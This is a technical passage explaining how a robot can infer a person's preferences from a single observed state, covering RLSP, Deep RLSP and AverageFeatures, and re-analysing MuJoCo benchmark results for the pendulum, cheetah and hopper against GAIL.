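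| Difference | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Weights from AverageFeatures | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference contains only the vase, the one thing in this final state that depended on Alice's choice. AverageFeatures ignores the vase and rewards the door, where she would have ended up whatever she wanted. Its weights are the same as those of the indifferent Alice, who does better by walking through the vase. Averaging over more rooms doesn't correct this error, because it removes chance variation from φ(s_0) but not the undirected average.

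Methods that fit a reward by maximum likelihood make this subtraction automatically. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) applies the same formula to whole trajectories instead of final states. A trajectory's probability is its probability under a baseline policy, multiplied by the exponential of its reward and rescaled. The gradient is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones, with a small correction for sampling error. In the paper's racetrack experiment, one feature marks the finish line, one marks driving off the track, and one equals 1 in every state. The constant feature has the same total in every trajectory of a given length, so the subtraction cancels it. AverageFeatures would give it at least as large a weight as either informative feature.

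*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a one-step model to a language model's moves, scoring each action by the state it leads to. The observer knows which other actions were available, so the fit compares the chosen next state with the ones the agent passed up. An observer who sees only s_0 doesn't know these alternatives and has to use p_0 for the comparison.

That comparison need not take much work. Boularias and colleagues estimate the expected totals from sampled trajectories without a model of the dynamics, and in the racetrack experiment they drew the samples with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Lindner and Shah trained their feature function on recordings of a random policy, so they could have averaged the features in those recordings and subtracted the result.

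In their experiments with simulated animals, though, this might have changed little. They learned the features with a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a state into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the state from it. Standard training also pushes those numbers towards a bell curve centred on zero. If it succeeds, the average features of the random recordings are already close to zero, so AverageFeatures loses little by not subtracting them. In the small worlds, where people wrote the features by hand, nothing keeps the average near zero.

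The one-step model compares only final states, whereas RLSP compares feature totals over the whole past. It also stops after the first step from θ = 0, whereas RLSP keeps updating θ. Lindner and Shah describe their own gradient as rewarding the features of the simulated past and punishing those of the current policy, so the updates stop when the two match. AverageFeatures has no such stopping point because it doesn't compute the behavior its reward would produce.

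### Corrections in rewards based on images

The same issue arises when a robot's goal is a picture or a sentence. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes methods that turn the goal and the robot's current camera image into feature vectors, using networks such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. The reward is the *cosine similarity* between the two vectors, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. Much of the similarity can come from things that are in every image, such as the robot itself.

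*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduces this effect by adding a description of the default situation. For a simulated humanoid, the goal might be "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline's vector to the goal's represents the change the task requires. The method projects the image's vector onto the line through those two points, which removes differences unrelated to kneeling. A parameter sets the strength of this correction, and setting it to zero restores the plain similarity reward. Somebody has to write the baseline, just as an observer of Alice's room has to estimate what undirected behaviour would have left there.

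*Reward-Zero* (2026) also penalises resemblance to a baseline. On a small test of whether a reward rises as a task progresses, its method was 72% accurate, compared with 67% for the best of the methods that first describe each image in words. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, since the two methods also differ in how they process images.

### The answer depends on how the features are written

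Any feature can be written in several equivalent ways. When the total number of vases is fixed, a count of broken vases gives the same information as a count of intact ones. With one vase, if b is the number broken, the number intact is 1 − b. A weight of −1 on b rewards the same behaviour as a weight of +1 on 1 − b, because the two rewards differ only by a constant, which can't affect anyone's choices here.

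Subtracting the undirected average from φ(s_0) respects this equivalence. For an intact vase, the result is 0 − ½ = −½ if the feature counts broken vases and 1 − ½ = +½ if it counts intact ones, and both favour keeping the vase whole. AverageFeatures gives the broken-vase count a weight of 0 and the intact-vase count a positive weight. Adding a constant to a feature changes φ(s_0) and the undirected average equally, so the constant cancels only if the rule subtracts one from the other.

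AverageFeatures can also infer the reverse of a preference, which is worse than missing it. Suppose a robot finds the surface of an ice rink at −5 °C (23 °F). If temperature is the only feature, AverageFeatures gives it a weight of −1 in Celsius and +1 in Fahrenheit, so a robot with a Celsius thermometer keeps cooling the ice and one with a Fahrenheit thermometer melts it. If the rink would be at 15 °C (59 °F) had nobody intervened, subtracting that temperature gives −20 in Celsius and −36 in Fahrenheit, so both robots cool the ice.

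Subtraction doesn't remove every dependence on units. If a designer measures a length in centimetres instead of metres, both the feature and its first-step weight become 100 times larger, so its contribution to the reward becomes 10,000 times larger relative to the other features. Fitting θ all the way to the maximum of the likelihood would avoid this, because a feature 100 times larger would get a weight 100 times smaller. A prior that treats all weights alike would restore some of the dependence.

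### Going further, or staying at a value

Even the robot that correctly cools the ice has no reason to stop at −5 °C. With a weight of −1 on the temperature in Celsius, it earns 5 per step at −5 °C, 10 at −10 °C and 30 at −30 °C. A weighted sum can favour more of a feature or less of it, but it can't favour a middle value unless another feature encodes that value. RLSP has the same limit because it also assumes a weighted sum.

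A reward for resemblance would normally penalise the distance from the observed features. Expanding the squared distance shows what AverageFeatures leaves out:

−||φ(s) − φ(s_0)||² = 2 φ(s_0)·φ(s) − ||φ(s)||² − ||φ(s_0)||².

The last term is the same for every s. Apart from scale, AverageFeatures is the first term on the right, without the −||φ(s)||² that penalises large feature values. The two rewards rank states identically if all feature vectors have the same length. Otherwise a state whose features overshoot those of s_0 can score higher than s_0, and Waypoints has the same weakness because it also uses a dot product. Cosine similarity stops a robot from gaining reward by doubling all its features, but it still gives s_0 and a state with twice its features the same score.

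Adding the square of the temperature as a feature makes the right reward possible. If x is the temperature in Celsius, the reward −10x − x² is highest at −5. AverageFeatures still doesn't find it. The observed features are x = −5 and x² = 25, so before scaling, AverageFeatures produces the reward −5x + 25x², which is 650 at −5 °C and 2,550 at −10 °C. A squared feature is never negative, so AverageFeatures can't give it the negative weight that would make the robot stop.

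Giving each value its own feature, equal to 1 at that value and 0 elsewhere, does help. Abbeel and Ng did this for the distance to the nearest car, using ten features for distances from seven car lengths on one side to two on the other. With such features for the ice's temperature, AverageFeatures would reward −5 °C and nothing else. But −4 °C would then be no better than 30 °C, and any value that happened to occur in s_0 would become a target.

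Whether to go further or stay put depends partly on how much Alice wants, which can't be inferred from s_0. Two apples in a basket could be the start of a large harvest or all the apples she wanted. AverageFeatures assumes that more is better. The deviation penalty that Shah and colleagues tested treats two apples as the right number, so a third apple would increase the penalty.

### The five small worlds again

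Lindner and Shah ran AverageFeatures in the same five grid worlds as RLSP, with the features that Shah and colleagues wrote by hand. These features are never negative, so AverageFeatures can't infer a dislike of anything in these worlds, even though the true reward in three of them penalises something being broken.

The observed room contains no broken vases, so AverageFeatures gives broken vases a weight of 0 and the robot has no reason to go round the vase on the direct route. Tuning λ can't help because neither the inferred reward nor the instruction includes the vase. Lindner and Shah say that counting unbroken vases would probably fix the problem. It would in the example with two routes, where, before scaling, going round would be worth 6 for the intact vase plus 3 for the door, and going through would be worth 5 for the door. But a designer who knows to count intact vases has already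 supplied the preference that the method was supposed to infer.

In the toy train example, broken trains also get a weight of 0, while the train's position in s_0 gets a positive weight. A running train passes that position once per circuit, but a broken one could stay there permanently, so this reward can favour breaking the train when it reaches that position. If the observer knew where the train started and how long it had been running, the subtraction would remove the weight on the position, because an undirected Alice would nearly always have left the train in the same place.

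If the observer doesn't know the starting position, subtracting one overall average isn't enough. On a track with eight equally likely positions, the feature for the observed position would differ from its average by 1 − ⅛ = ⅞, although Alice had no influence on it. The observer has to make the comparison separately for each possible starting state. RLSP does this by calculating how each of Alice's actions changed the expected features, and walking about the room doesn't change where the train will be.

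One of Alice's two spare batteries remains in s_0, so AverageFeatures gives batteries a positive weight and the robot hoards them. An undirected Alice would seldom have carried a battery to the train. Suppose she would have done so 20% of the time, and the train would otherwise have stopped. She would then have left 1.8 spare batteries and 0.2 running trains on average. Subtracting these averages from the one spare battery and one running train in s_0 gives −0.8 for batteries and +0.8 for a running train. AverageFeatures gets the sign of the battery weight wrong because it doesn't account for s_0 having fewer batteries than an undirected Alice would have left.

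The inferred reward gives a running train the same positive weight as an unused battery, because both features equal 1 in s_0. If the robot uses the last battery, it loses one unit of reward on every later step, while the train runs for at most ten steps on that battery. Leaving aside the weight on the train's position, using the battery therefore never increases the robot's total inferred reward.

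AverageFeatures partly succeeds in the apples environment. The two apples in the basket give apples in baskets a positive weight, and for once the method is right to assume that more is better. But each square of the grid also has its own feature, so the robot earns reward for standing where Alice stood in s_0, which interferes with its harvesting. Any apples still on the trees get a positive weight too, which reduces the reward for picking them.

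The subtraction would make the weight on tree apples negative if Alice had left fewer apples on the trees than someone acting without a goal would, but it would not remove the weight on her final square. If a random walker were equally likely to be on any of 30 squares, the difference for that square would still be 29/30. This error comes from reducing her history to its last state. Over the whole past, she also spent time beside the trees, at the basket and on the squares between them, so her final square need not stand out.

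AverageFeatures gives broken vases a weight of 0, so the robot is free to walk through the far-away vase. RLSP's weight was also near zero here, but AverageFeatures gives the same weight for the vase on Alice's direct route, where the evidence was quite different. Counting unbroken vases instead would make the robot spare the far-away vase, but again without any evidence that Alice cared about it. If an undirected Alice would almost never have reached it, the average number of intact vases would be close to 1. Subtracting that average from the observed 1 would leave a weight near zero, and the same correction would also give a weight near zero if broken vases were counted.

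## Simulating the past with learned models

RLSP has to list every possible state, which it can't do for a simulated animal whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. In 2021, Lindner and Shah replaced the average over all pasts with an average over 200 sampled pasts. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples each past by simulating backwards from the observed state.

### Guessing the last action, then the state before it

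A program that simulates the future alternates between a policy and the dynamics. Deep RLSP simulates the past by alternating between two neural networks. The *inverse policy* predicts which action Alice took just before she reached state s_{t+1}, and the *inverse dynamics model* then predicts the state s_t in which she took that action. Feeding s_t back into the inverse policy gives the action before that, and repeating this T times gives a complete past. This differs from the usual meaning of "inverse dynamics model", which is a model that infers the action between two known states, as in the survey by Burnwal and colleagues.

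Sampling one step at a time is legitimate because, once the observer knows s_{t+1}, later events add nothing about what came before it. The probability of a past therefore splits into a product:

p(past | s_0, θ) = ∏ p(a_t | s_{t+1}, θ) · p(s_t | a_t, s_{t+1}, θ), with t running from −1 back to −T.

To train the inverse policy, the algorithm first learns an ordinary policy for the current θ using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. Soft actor-critic rewards randomness as well as success, so the policy approximates Boltzmann rationality. The algorithm then runs this policy and trains a network to predict each action from the state that followed. Several actions can lead to the same state, so the network outputs a mixture of five bell curves instead of a single action. This training has to continue after every change to θ, because changing the reward changes the policy's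 behavior.

The inverse dynamics model also depends on θ in principle. If Alice has just stepped onto the vase's square and the vase is in pieces, the probability that it was whole before that step depends on how likely she was to have broken it earlier. But Lindner and Shah train this model once, on 1,000 recordings of random behaviour. In MuJoCo, this matters little because an action and its result almost determine the previous state. In a room full of breakable objects, the model's predictions would reflect how often random behaviour breaks things.

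### Backward features minus forward features

Deep RLSP estimates the gradient in three steps. It simulates backwards from s_0 and adds up the features along each past. It then goes to the inferred beginning of each past, s_{−T}, runs the current policy forwards for T steps and adds up those features too. Finally, it subtracts one average from the other:

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) ≈ average of Σ φ(s_t) over backward trajectories − average of Σ φ(s′_t) over forward trajectories, with t running from −T to 0 in both sums.

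The backward trajectories show what Alice must have done, and the forward ones show what she would have done if θ were right. Only the backward trajectories have to pass through s_0.

The earlier example of two walks past a vase shows how an update works. The only feature equals 1 while the vase is broken, and at θ = 0 Alice breaks a whole vase on half her walks. The table gives the feature totals for each past that the inverse models might generate.

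| Simulated past | Backward total | Average forward total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole throughout | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Broken on the first walk | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Broken on the second walk | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Already broken at the start | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the observer finds the vase whole, only the past in the top row is possible, so the estimate is −1.25, the same as RLSP's exact value. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Lindner and Shah used, the weight on broken vases moves from 0 to −0.0125. The algorithm then retrains the policy, which now breaks the vase slightly less often. Next, it updates the inverse policy and repeats the calculation.

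If the vase is broken and the observer knows it started whole, the vase is twice as likely to have broken on the first walk as on the second. The average difference is then 0.42, which again matches RLSP.

The match is exact because Alice's action fully determines what happens next. In general, the exact gradient also has a term that corrects for chance, which Lindner and Shah drop because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero. But chance doesn't average out when the observer has only one state. Suppose that, in a single step, a draught knocks the vase over half the time whatever Alice does. If the vase is still whole, the backward total is 0 and the forward average is ½, so the estimator mistakenly lowers the weight on broken vases. The omitted term would have been +½, cancelling the error. The problem hardly arises in MuJoCo, where the dynamics are almost deterministic.

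### Features from random behaviour

Deep RLSP still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A neural network could in principle learn the whole reward, features included, from the same gradient. Lindner and Shah rejected this because a gradient derived from one state contains too little information to show which properties of the state matter, so the network might reward only s_0.

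They instead learned the features by training their variational autoencoder on 100 recorded runs of a random policy. The autoencoder turns each state into 30 numbers, which are the features. The simulated animals' states contain fewer than 30 numbers, so the autoencoder describes these states in a new way without having to compress them.

Lindner and Shah trained their autoencoder with a thousandth of the usual push towards a bell curve centred on zero, which made the reconstructions much better. The average features of random behaviour may therefore be some distance from zero. If so, AverageFeatures loses more by not subtracting them than it would with a standard autoencoder.

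Learning features this way depends on what the recordings contain. In the small grid worlds, a door is just a location, and nothing in a recording of random movement marks it as important, so the researchers kept the hand-written features. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, a random policy drops the pole almost immediately, and the inverse dynamics model never learned what a balanced pole looks like. The researchers added recordings of an expert balancing the pole, so the training data included the behaviour that the algorithm was supposed to infer.

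### What the method has besides the state

| Information or assumption | What Deep RLSP uses it for |
|---|---|
| A simulator that can start from any state | Training the policy, running it forwards and correcting simulated transitions |
| Recordings of interaction with the environment, usually random | Learning the features and the inverse dynamics |
| The person was nearly optimal, with Boltzmann-rational mistakes | Predicting behaviour from θ |
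| The state contains everything relevant | Simulating the past without a longer record |
| The person and the robot have the same body | Using the inferred policy directly as the robot's policy |

The simulator is the hardest of these to provide outside a laboratory. In the experiments, MuJoCo was both the world and the simulator, so its predictions were exact. The algorithm also uses the simulator to reduce the error from poor backward guesses. Before storing a simulated step for later training, it starts the simulator in the guessed earlier state, takes the guessed action and records the resulting state.

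Lindner and Shah point out that the assumption that the robot and the person have the same body would not hold in a realistic application. A robot acting for a person would have a different body, so it would need some way to turn the inferred preferences into behaviour of its own.

### Ten steps back

Deep RLSP begins with a horizon of one step. It adds another step when the gradient is small enough, or after ten updates at the latest, up to T = 10. Lindner and Shah found this gradual lengthening crucial, since backward and forward trajectories are much easier to match over a short horizon, and the inverse models have less time to drift.

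They also tried horizons of up to 30 steps but got worse results. The simulated pasts looked reasonable up to about ten steps, but errors grew much larger beyond that. Each guess becomes the input to the next, so mistakes compound. If every backward step made an existing error 20% larger, the error would grow about sixfold in ten steps and 237-fold in thirty.

A simulated past of ten steps can contain a useful part of an animal's stride, but it misses most of the history that makes a room informative. One of Alice's crossings took six steps, so ten steps cover fewer than two crossings, and an intact vase is strong evidence only after many. For a house of cards, the ten steps might begin with nearly every card in place, which would leave out the effort that shows how much the builder cared.

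### When the simulated past is no past at all

The estimator doesn't include where Alice started. In exact inference, this information would enter through the inverse models. Lindner and Shah give the example of Alice leaving San Francisco airport. If she began in New York, the inverse policy should propose a different flight than if she began in Tokyo. This would require training both inverse models only on trajectories of length T that start where she did.

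The models are instead trained on more varied trajectories. This keeps the training data close to the states on which they will be used, and it works when the starting point is unknown. It also makes the choice of T much less important, so the algorithm can start with T = 1 and increase it.

The drawback is that the algorithm can infer a past in which Alice did nothing. Suppose the current reward makes standing still in s_0 the best policy. An inverse policy trained on that behaviour will predict that she was standing still before, so every backward trajectory stays in s_0, where any house of cards is already built. The forward trajectories also start and stay in s_0, so the difference is zero and learning stops.

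Lindner and Shah did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, probably because a cheetah in mid-stride can't stay in the same state, since its velocities carry it into a new one. Most rooms can stay as they are, so the risk is greater with them.

One partial remedy was to weight each simulated past by the cosine similarity between its inferred beginning and a known starting state. This changed nothing in the grid worlds and made little consistent difference in MuJoCo. The correction is crude because two states can be numerically similar even if one can't lead to s_0 in the time available.

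### What they tried without success

Lindner and Shah tried to replace the simulator with forward dynamics learned from recordings. The inferred reward and policy worked inside the learned model but failed in the real environment. A recurrent model that learned the features and dynamics together failed in the same way.

Continuing to train the features and the inverse dynamics model during the search for θ did not help, and sometimes made the results much worse. The weights in θ refer to particular features, so if those features change, the same weights describe a different reward. The other networks also had to keep adapting to the new features and forgot what they had learned. Letting the inverse dynamics model output several possible earlier states did not help either, probably because there is rarely more than one in MuJoCo.

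For balancing on one leg and for jumping, Deep RLSP also failed to find a reward that could safely guide a stronger optimiser, although it learned something useful about how to behave. The policy it produced while learning the reward was better than one trained thoroughly on the final reward. The thoroughly trained policies jumped erratically, fell over or did forward flips. More policy training between updates reduced the gap in preliminary trials but took too much computing time to test fully.

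### Backward models since 2021

In 2021, Lindner and Shah thought their simple models were unlikely to work in much larger environments or on real robots, but they expected their method to benefit from advances in learned simulation. Researchers have since built better backward models, mainly for *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy from a fixed log of actions and rewards. These models generate extra trajectories leading to states in the log, which can make up for gaps in the data.

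Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, used an inverse policy and an inverse dynamics model, as Deep RLSP does. Their method only needs a variety of possible pasts, and for easy tasks they suggest choosing the backward actions uniformly at random. Reward inference needs pasts in the right proportions for each candidate θ, because those proportions determine the gradient.

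Later models generate a whole past at once instead of guessing one step back at a time. *RTDiff* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a trajectory ending in a chosen state. Yang and Wang compared fixed lengths of one, three, five and ten steps on six maze and kitchen tasks. Five steps worked best on all six, and performance fell at ten because longer pasts strayed into situations unlike the data and became unrealistic. Cutting off each past where it began to stray worked better than any fixed length. *BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chi and colleagues, 2025) joins generated pasts to generated futures, each five steps long by default. Without a filter, some of its trajectories contained impossible states.

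The researchers chose these lengths to improve a policy rather than to reconstruct history, so the lengths don't directly measure how far back a modern model can reconstruct the past. But they don't suggest that the ten-step limit has been overcome. Errors in forward models also remain a difficulty. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reliability-Guaranteed Sequence Modeling* (2025) is still motivated by the problem that small errors compound within a few steps.

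The missing starting point looks easier to recover. In *Uni[MASK]*, Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022) trained one network to fill in any missing parts of a trajectory. Given only a final state, it can generate a likely history, and given states at several times, it can predict what happened between them. An observer could therefore give it both Alice's starting point and s_0. The demonstration used ten-step trajectories in a four-by-four grid, and the researchers had to resample some predictions of earlier steps because they broke the environment's rules. The network also learned from recordings of the agent whose history it reconstructed. Deep RLSP has no recordings of Alice, so it would have to generate new trajectories and retrain such a network whenever θ changed.

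None of these systems infers a reward from its starting state, and Deep RLSP appears to have no direct successor that does. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tackles a similar problem, inferring preferences that an instruction leaves unstated, but it gives the robot several demonstrations because one isn't enough to identify which preference matters.

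## Running, hopping and balancing: the methods compared

Lindner and Shah tested Deep RLSP on three simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The *inverted pendulum* is a pole hinged to a cart, which has to keep moving to hold the pole upright. The *cheetah* is a two-legged runner and the *hopper* has a single leg, and both move only in a vertical plane. AverageFeatures, which had done badly in the grid worlds, easily beat Deep RLSP at making the cheetah run backwards but failed completely at balancing the pole.

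### From an expert to a sampled state

For each task, Lindner and Shah trained an expert policy on the true reward with soft actor-critic. They then sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from the expert's behaviour, from which each method had to infer what the expert was doing. This approach is attractive because it needs so little from people. Lindner and Shah point out that an earlier method that learns from human preferences needed 750 comparisons of video clips to make the cheetah run.

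Deep RLSP trains its policy only briefly between updates to the reward. The researchers therefore trained a policy on the final reward for two million steps (60,000 for the pole) and scored it by the true reward, which the algorithm had no access to. This score measures behaviour, so a wrong reward can still score well if it produces the right movement.

The comparison also included *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which imitates an expert without trying to recover the expert's true reward. GAIL trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, and it rewards the learner for moves that look like the expert's. GAIL had more information than the other methods because, for every state they received, it received a transition (the state, the expert's action and the next state).

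The table gives the average *return* (the total true reward in an episode) over three training runs with different random seeds. Standard errors are in brackets. With one state, Waypoints is identical to AverageFeatures, so it has no separate result. A fall ends the episode under the first hopper scoring, while under the second the episode continues with a penalty.

| Task and expert's return | States | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
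|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole (1,000) | 1 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | – | 1,000 (0) |
| | 10 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 4 (1) | 1,000 (0) |
| | 50 | 339 (331) | 6 (4) | 3.7 (0.3) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah forward (13,236) | 1 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | – | −288 (55) |
| | 10 | 6,917 (421) | 6,245 (2,352) | −10 (23) | −296 (172) |
| | 50 | 6,078 (589) | 4,504 (2,970) | −126 (38) | −54 (295) |
| Cheetah backward (13,361) | 1 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | – | −335 (46) |
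| | 10 | 7,917 (249) | 12,829 (651) | −80 (388) | −283 (45) |
| | 50 | 7,588 (171) | 11,616 (178) | −509 (87) | 2,113 (1,015) |
| Hopper, fall ends episode (3,274) | 1 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | – | 991 (9) |
| | 10 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 58 (7) | 813 (200) |
| | 50 | 72 (1) | 65 (36) | 14 (4) | 501 (227) |
| Hopper, fall costs a penalty (3,363) | 1 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | – | 990 (9) |
| | 10 | 2,998 (62) | 3,103 (64) | 709 (133) | 784 (229) |
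| | 50 | 1,667 (737) | 2,078 (581) | 1,612 (785) | 508 (259) |

### Recovering the individual runs

There are only three runs, so if their mean is m and their standard error is e, the best run must lie between m + e and m + 2e, and the worst between m − 2e and m − e.

For Deep RLSP on the pole with one state, m is 303 and e is 299, so the worst run scored at most about 4. Returns can't be negative, because the policy earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. The only scores that fit are one near 900 and two that add up to about 8. Deep RLSP therefore probably learned to balance the pole in one of three runs, and no run scored near the average of 303.

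The figures for 10 and 50 states each fit one perfect run and two failures. Lindner and Shah report another set of pole runs in an appendix, with means of 6, 667 and 5. The mean of 667 has a standard error of 333, which fits two perfect runs and one failure, while the other two means are too low for even one success. If all six averages cover three runs each, Deep RLSP balanced the pole in 5 of 18 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 53%. Deep RLSP does sometimes work, whereas the AverageFeatures policies dropped the pole within a few steps whatever the number of states.

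The same calculation gives different results for the two cheetah tasks. AverageFeatures is clearly better than Deep RLSP at running backwards. From one state, the worst AverageFeatures run scored at least 11,153 and the best Deep RLSP run at most 11,196, so the two methods' scores overlapped by at most 43 points. With 10 or 50 states, every AverageFeatures run beat every Deep RLSP run.

With one state, AverageFeatures leads at running forwards by 1,875 on average, but this is less than half the standard error of the difference. Its runs varied widely, with the best scoring at least 9,809 and the worst at most 3,123. With 10 and 50 states, Deep RLSP has the higher average, again by less than the uncertainty. These results don't show which method is better at running forwards.

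### The cheetah's speed is part of its state

Lindner and Shah were surprised by how well AverageFeatures did. They suggest that a single state specifies running forwards or backwards very well, since AverageFeatures can infer the direction with no knowledge of the dynamics beyond what the learned features contain. They acknowledge that the task is easier than it sounds, because a MuJoCo state includes velocities.

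The list of state variables supports this explanation. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reference page for the current version of this environment, lists 17 variables: 8 positions and angles, and 9 velocities, one of which is the body's forward speed. The usual reward is the forward speed, measured over one step, minus a small penalty for using the joints. With six joints and the default settings, that penalty is at most 0.6 per step. The forward-running expert earned about 13.2 per step, so nearly all of its reward came from a quantity the observer can read directly from the state.

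The observer still has to know which of the 17 numbers matters. AverageFeatures cannot identify it, and if the features were the raw readings, it would also give weight to each joint's velocity at the moment of the snapshot. These extra weights may do little harm because the joints swing back and forth, so their velocities average to zero over a complete stride and rewarding them adds nothing to the total. The body's vertical velocity also averages to zero, as does its rotational velocity unless the cheetah somersaults. Forward velocity can stay high for the whole episode, so it can dominate the total reward even if the snapshot gave other velocities large weights.

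AverageFeatures also benefits here because it tends to reward more of whatever appears in its input. The expert was running as fast as it could, so a reward for going even faster is correct.

The argument is only approximate, because AverageFeatures used the 30 features learned by the autoencoder instead of the raw readings. The autoencoder learned them from random behaviour, which is unlikely to include a cheetah running near the expert's speed. The features of a sprinting cheetah therefore depend on how the network extrapolates. If it extrapolates roughly linearly, speed could dominate the features too, but the returns alone can't confirm this. The argument also doesn't explain why AverageFeatures did so much better at running backwards than forwards, since the speed is equally visible in both cases.

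### A balanced pole gives readings near zero

According to the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, the pole's state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. All four start within 0.01 of zero, and a policy that balances well keeps the angle and both velocities small. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

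Suppose the features are these four readings, and the observer sees the cart still and in the middle, with the pole leaning 0.003 radians to the right and swinging back at 0.004 radians per second. AverageFeatures divides the vector of readings by its length, 0.005, which gives weights of 0.6 on the pole's angle and −0.8 on its angular velocity. These weights produce the following rewards.

| State of the pole | Reward from AverageFeatures |
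|---|---|
| Upright and still | 0 |
| As observed | 0.005 |
| Leaning 0.1 radians to the right, still | 0.06 |
| Leaning 0.1 radians to the left, still | −0.06 |

Under AverageFeatures, a pole leaning far to the right earns twelve times as much reward as the observed state, while a perfectly balanced one earns none. The observed lean was an accident, but the method rewards leaning further the same way. It also rescales the readings to length 1, which discards the most useful fact about them, that they were all close to zero.

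A large reading for the cheetah shows which direction to keep going in, while small readings for the pole show a value to stay at. A weighted sum of the readings can't reward staying at a value, as with the temperature of the ice rink. The learned features can combine the readings in more complicated ways, and they may not be near zero when the pole is balanced, but AverageFeatures would still reward going past their observed values.

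Deep RLSP also uses a weighted sum of learned features, so its successful runs show that such a reward can sometimes keep the pole up. It probably does better than AverageFeatures partly because it makes a comparison at each update that AverageFeatures does not. If the current policy lets the pole fall, the forward simulations contain falling poles, and Deep RLSP lowers the reward for the features that appear there.

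The pole task was the only one whose feature data included recordings of the expert. Even with one sampled state, Deep RLSP was using features shaped by many examples of the behaviour it had to infer, so its pole results do not come from that state alone. AverageFeatures did not succeed on this task even with the expert recordings in the feature data.

### Why 50 states often help no more than one

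All the sampled states for a task come from an expert doing the same thing. A cheetah in mid-sprint has a high forward speed in nearly every state, so a second state mostly repeats the information in the first. Further states would average out the joint velocities, but these already matter little if they cancel over each stride.

More states don't help AverageFeatures on the pole either. If the accidental leans are independent and centred on zero, the average of 50 is typically about seven times smaller than a single lean. But the rule then rescales this smaller vector to length 1, so the reward is as strong as before and its direction is still accidental.

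Extra states seem to make Deep RLSP more consistent on the cheetah. On the backward-running task, its worst run scored at most 2,997 with one state and at least 7,419 with ten. Going from 10 to 50 states didn't improve results further, perhaps because the remaining errors came from the learned features, the short simulated pasts or the training of the policy. On the penalty version of the hopper, the average fell from 2,998 to 1,667, although the standard error of 737 makes the size of the drop uncertain.

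Waypoints did badly on the cheetah with the same kind of data that served AverageFeatures well. One possible reason is that it rewards the best match with any observed state, so the joint velocities no longer cancel. Suppose two observed states have the same forward speed, 10, but one has a leg swinging forwards at 10 and the other has it swinging backwards at 10. AverageFeatures averages the leg velocities to zero and rewards only forward speed. Waypoints instead gives

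r = (forward speed + size of the leg's velocity) / √2.

A cheetah running at 10 with its leg moving at 10 earns about 14.1. A cheetah that stays in place while its leg swings back and forth at 20 earns the same, because each half of the swing matches one of the observed states. This example again uses raw readings, so it shows how Waypoints could go wrong, but the learned features might have caused a different problem.

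### Moving forwards or staying upright

The hopper has to move forward and keep its balance. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, its state contains 11 numbers, including its forward speed. In the standard version, its reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a very small penalty for effort. The episode ends if its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, the same tilt limit as for the pole.

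Under this scoring GAIL does far better than the other methods, but its policies stood still or fell over slowly, which kept the episode going for longer. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000, very close to the 991 that GAIL scored. Lindner and Shah noticed that the Deep RLSP policies looked reasonable on video despite their low scores. These policies hopped forwards, but they often fell and ended the episode. If the hopper never moves backwards, a return of 68 means that it stayed up for at most about 68 steps, or roughly half a second.

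The researchers then evaluated the same policies by penalizing falls instead of ending the episode early. With ten states, AverageFeatures scored 92% of the expert's return, Deep RLSP 89% and GAIL 23%. This fits the explanation from the cheetah and the pole, since AverageFeatures and Deep RLSP learned to move forward but not to stay within a narrow range of upright positions.

Both ways of scoring have drawbacks. The standard version hides that the hopper has learned something about moving forwards. The penalty version shows this, but a high score under it would be little reassurance with a real robot, because a fall could end the job.

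### A perfect score that shows very little

GAIL balanced the pole perfectly from a single transition, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The episode ends when the pole falls, so a policy can keep collecting positive reward only by keeping the pole up. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that a common form of GAIL's reward is always positive, so it encourages survival even if the discriminator has learned nothing useful about the expert.

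The documentation for imitation, the software library that supplied GAIL for these experiments, warns against testing reward learning in environments like this. A method can solve some of them by learning only whether the reward should be positive or negative. By default, the library now blocks GAIL training when episode length can vary.

This problem also complicates the other pole results. If training episodes ended when the pole fell, a learned reward that was negative near the upright position would have made letting it fall immediately the best strategy. The AverageFeatures policies, which lasted only three to six steps, may have been doing that. Deep RLSP's successful runs may have needed little more than a positive reward while the pole was up. The returns don't show whether a learned reward describes balance or merely has the right sign.

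The cheetah is a cleaner test because its episodes never end early. GAIL did badly there, with a negative average in five of the six conditions. It received only 1 to 50 expert transitions, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues describe about 200 as enough for GAIL on most MuJoCo tasks. Newer imitation methods need less data. In *Noise-Guided Transport*, Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2025) taught a simulated humanoid to walk from as few as 20 transitions. This worked even without the expert's actions, when the method learned from pairs of consecutive states.

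### Balancing on one leg, and jumping

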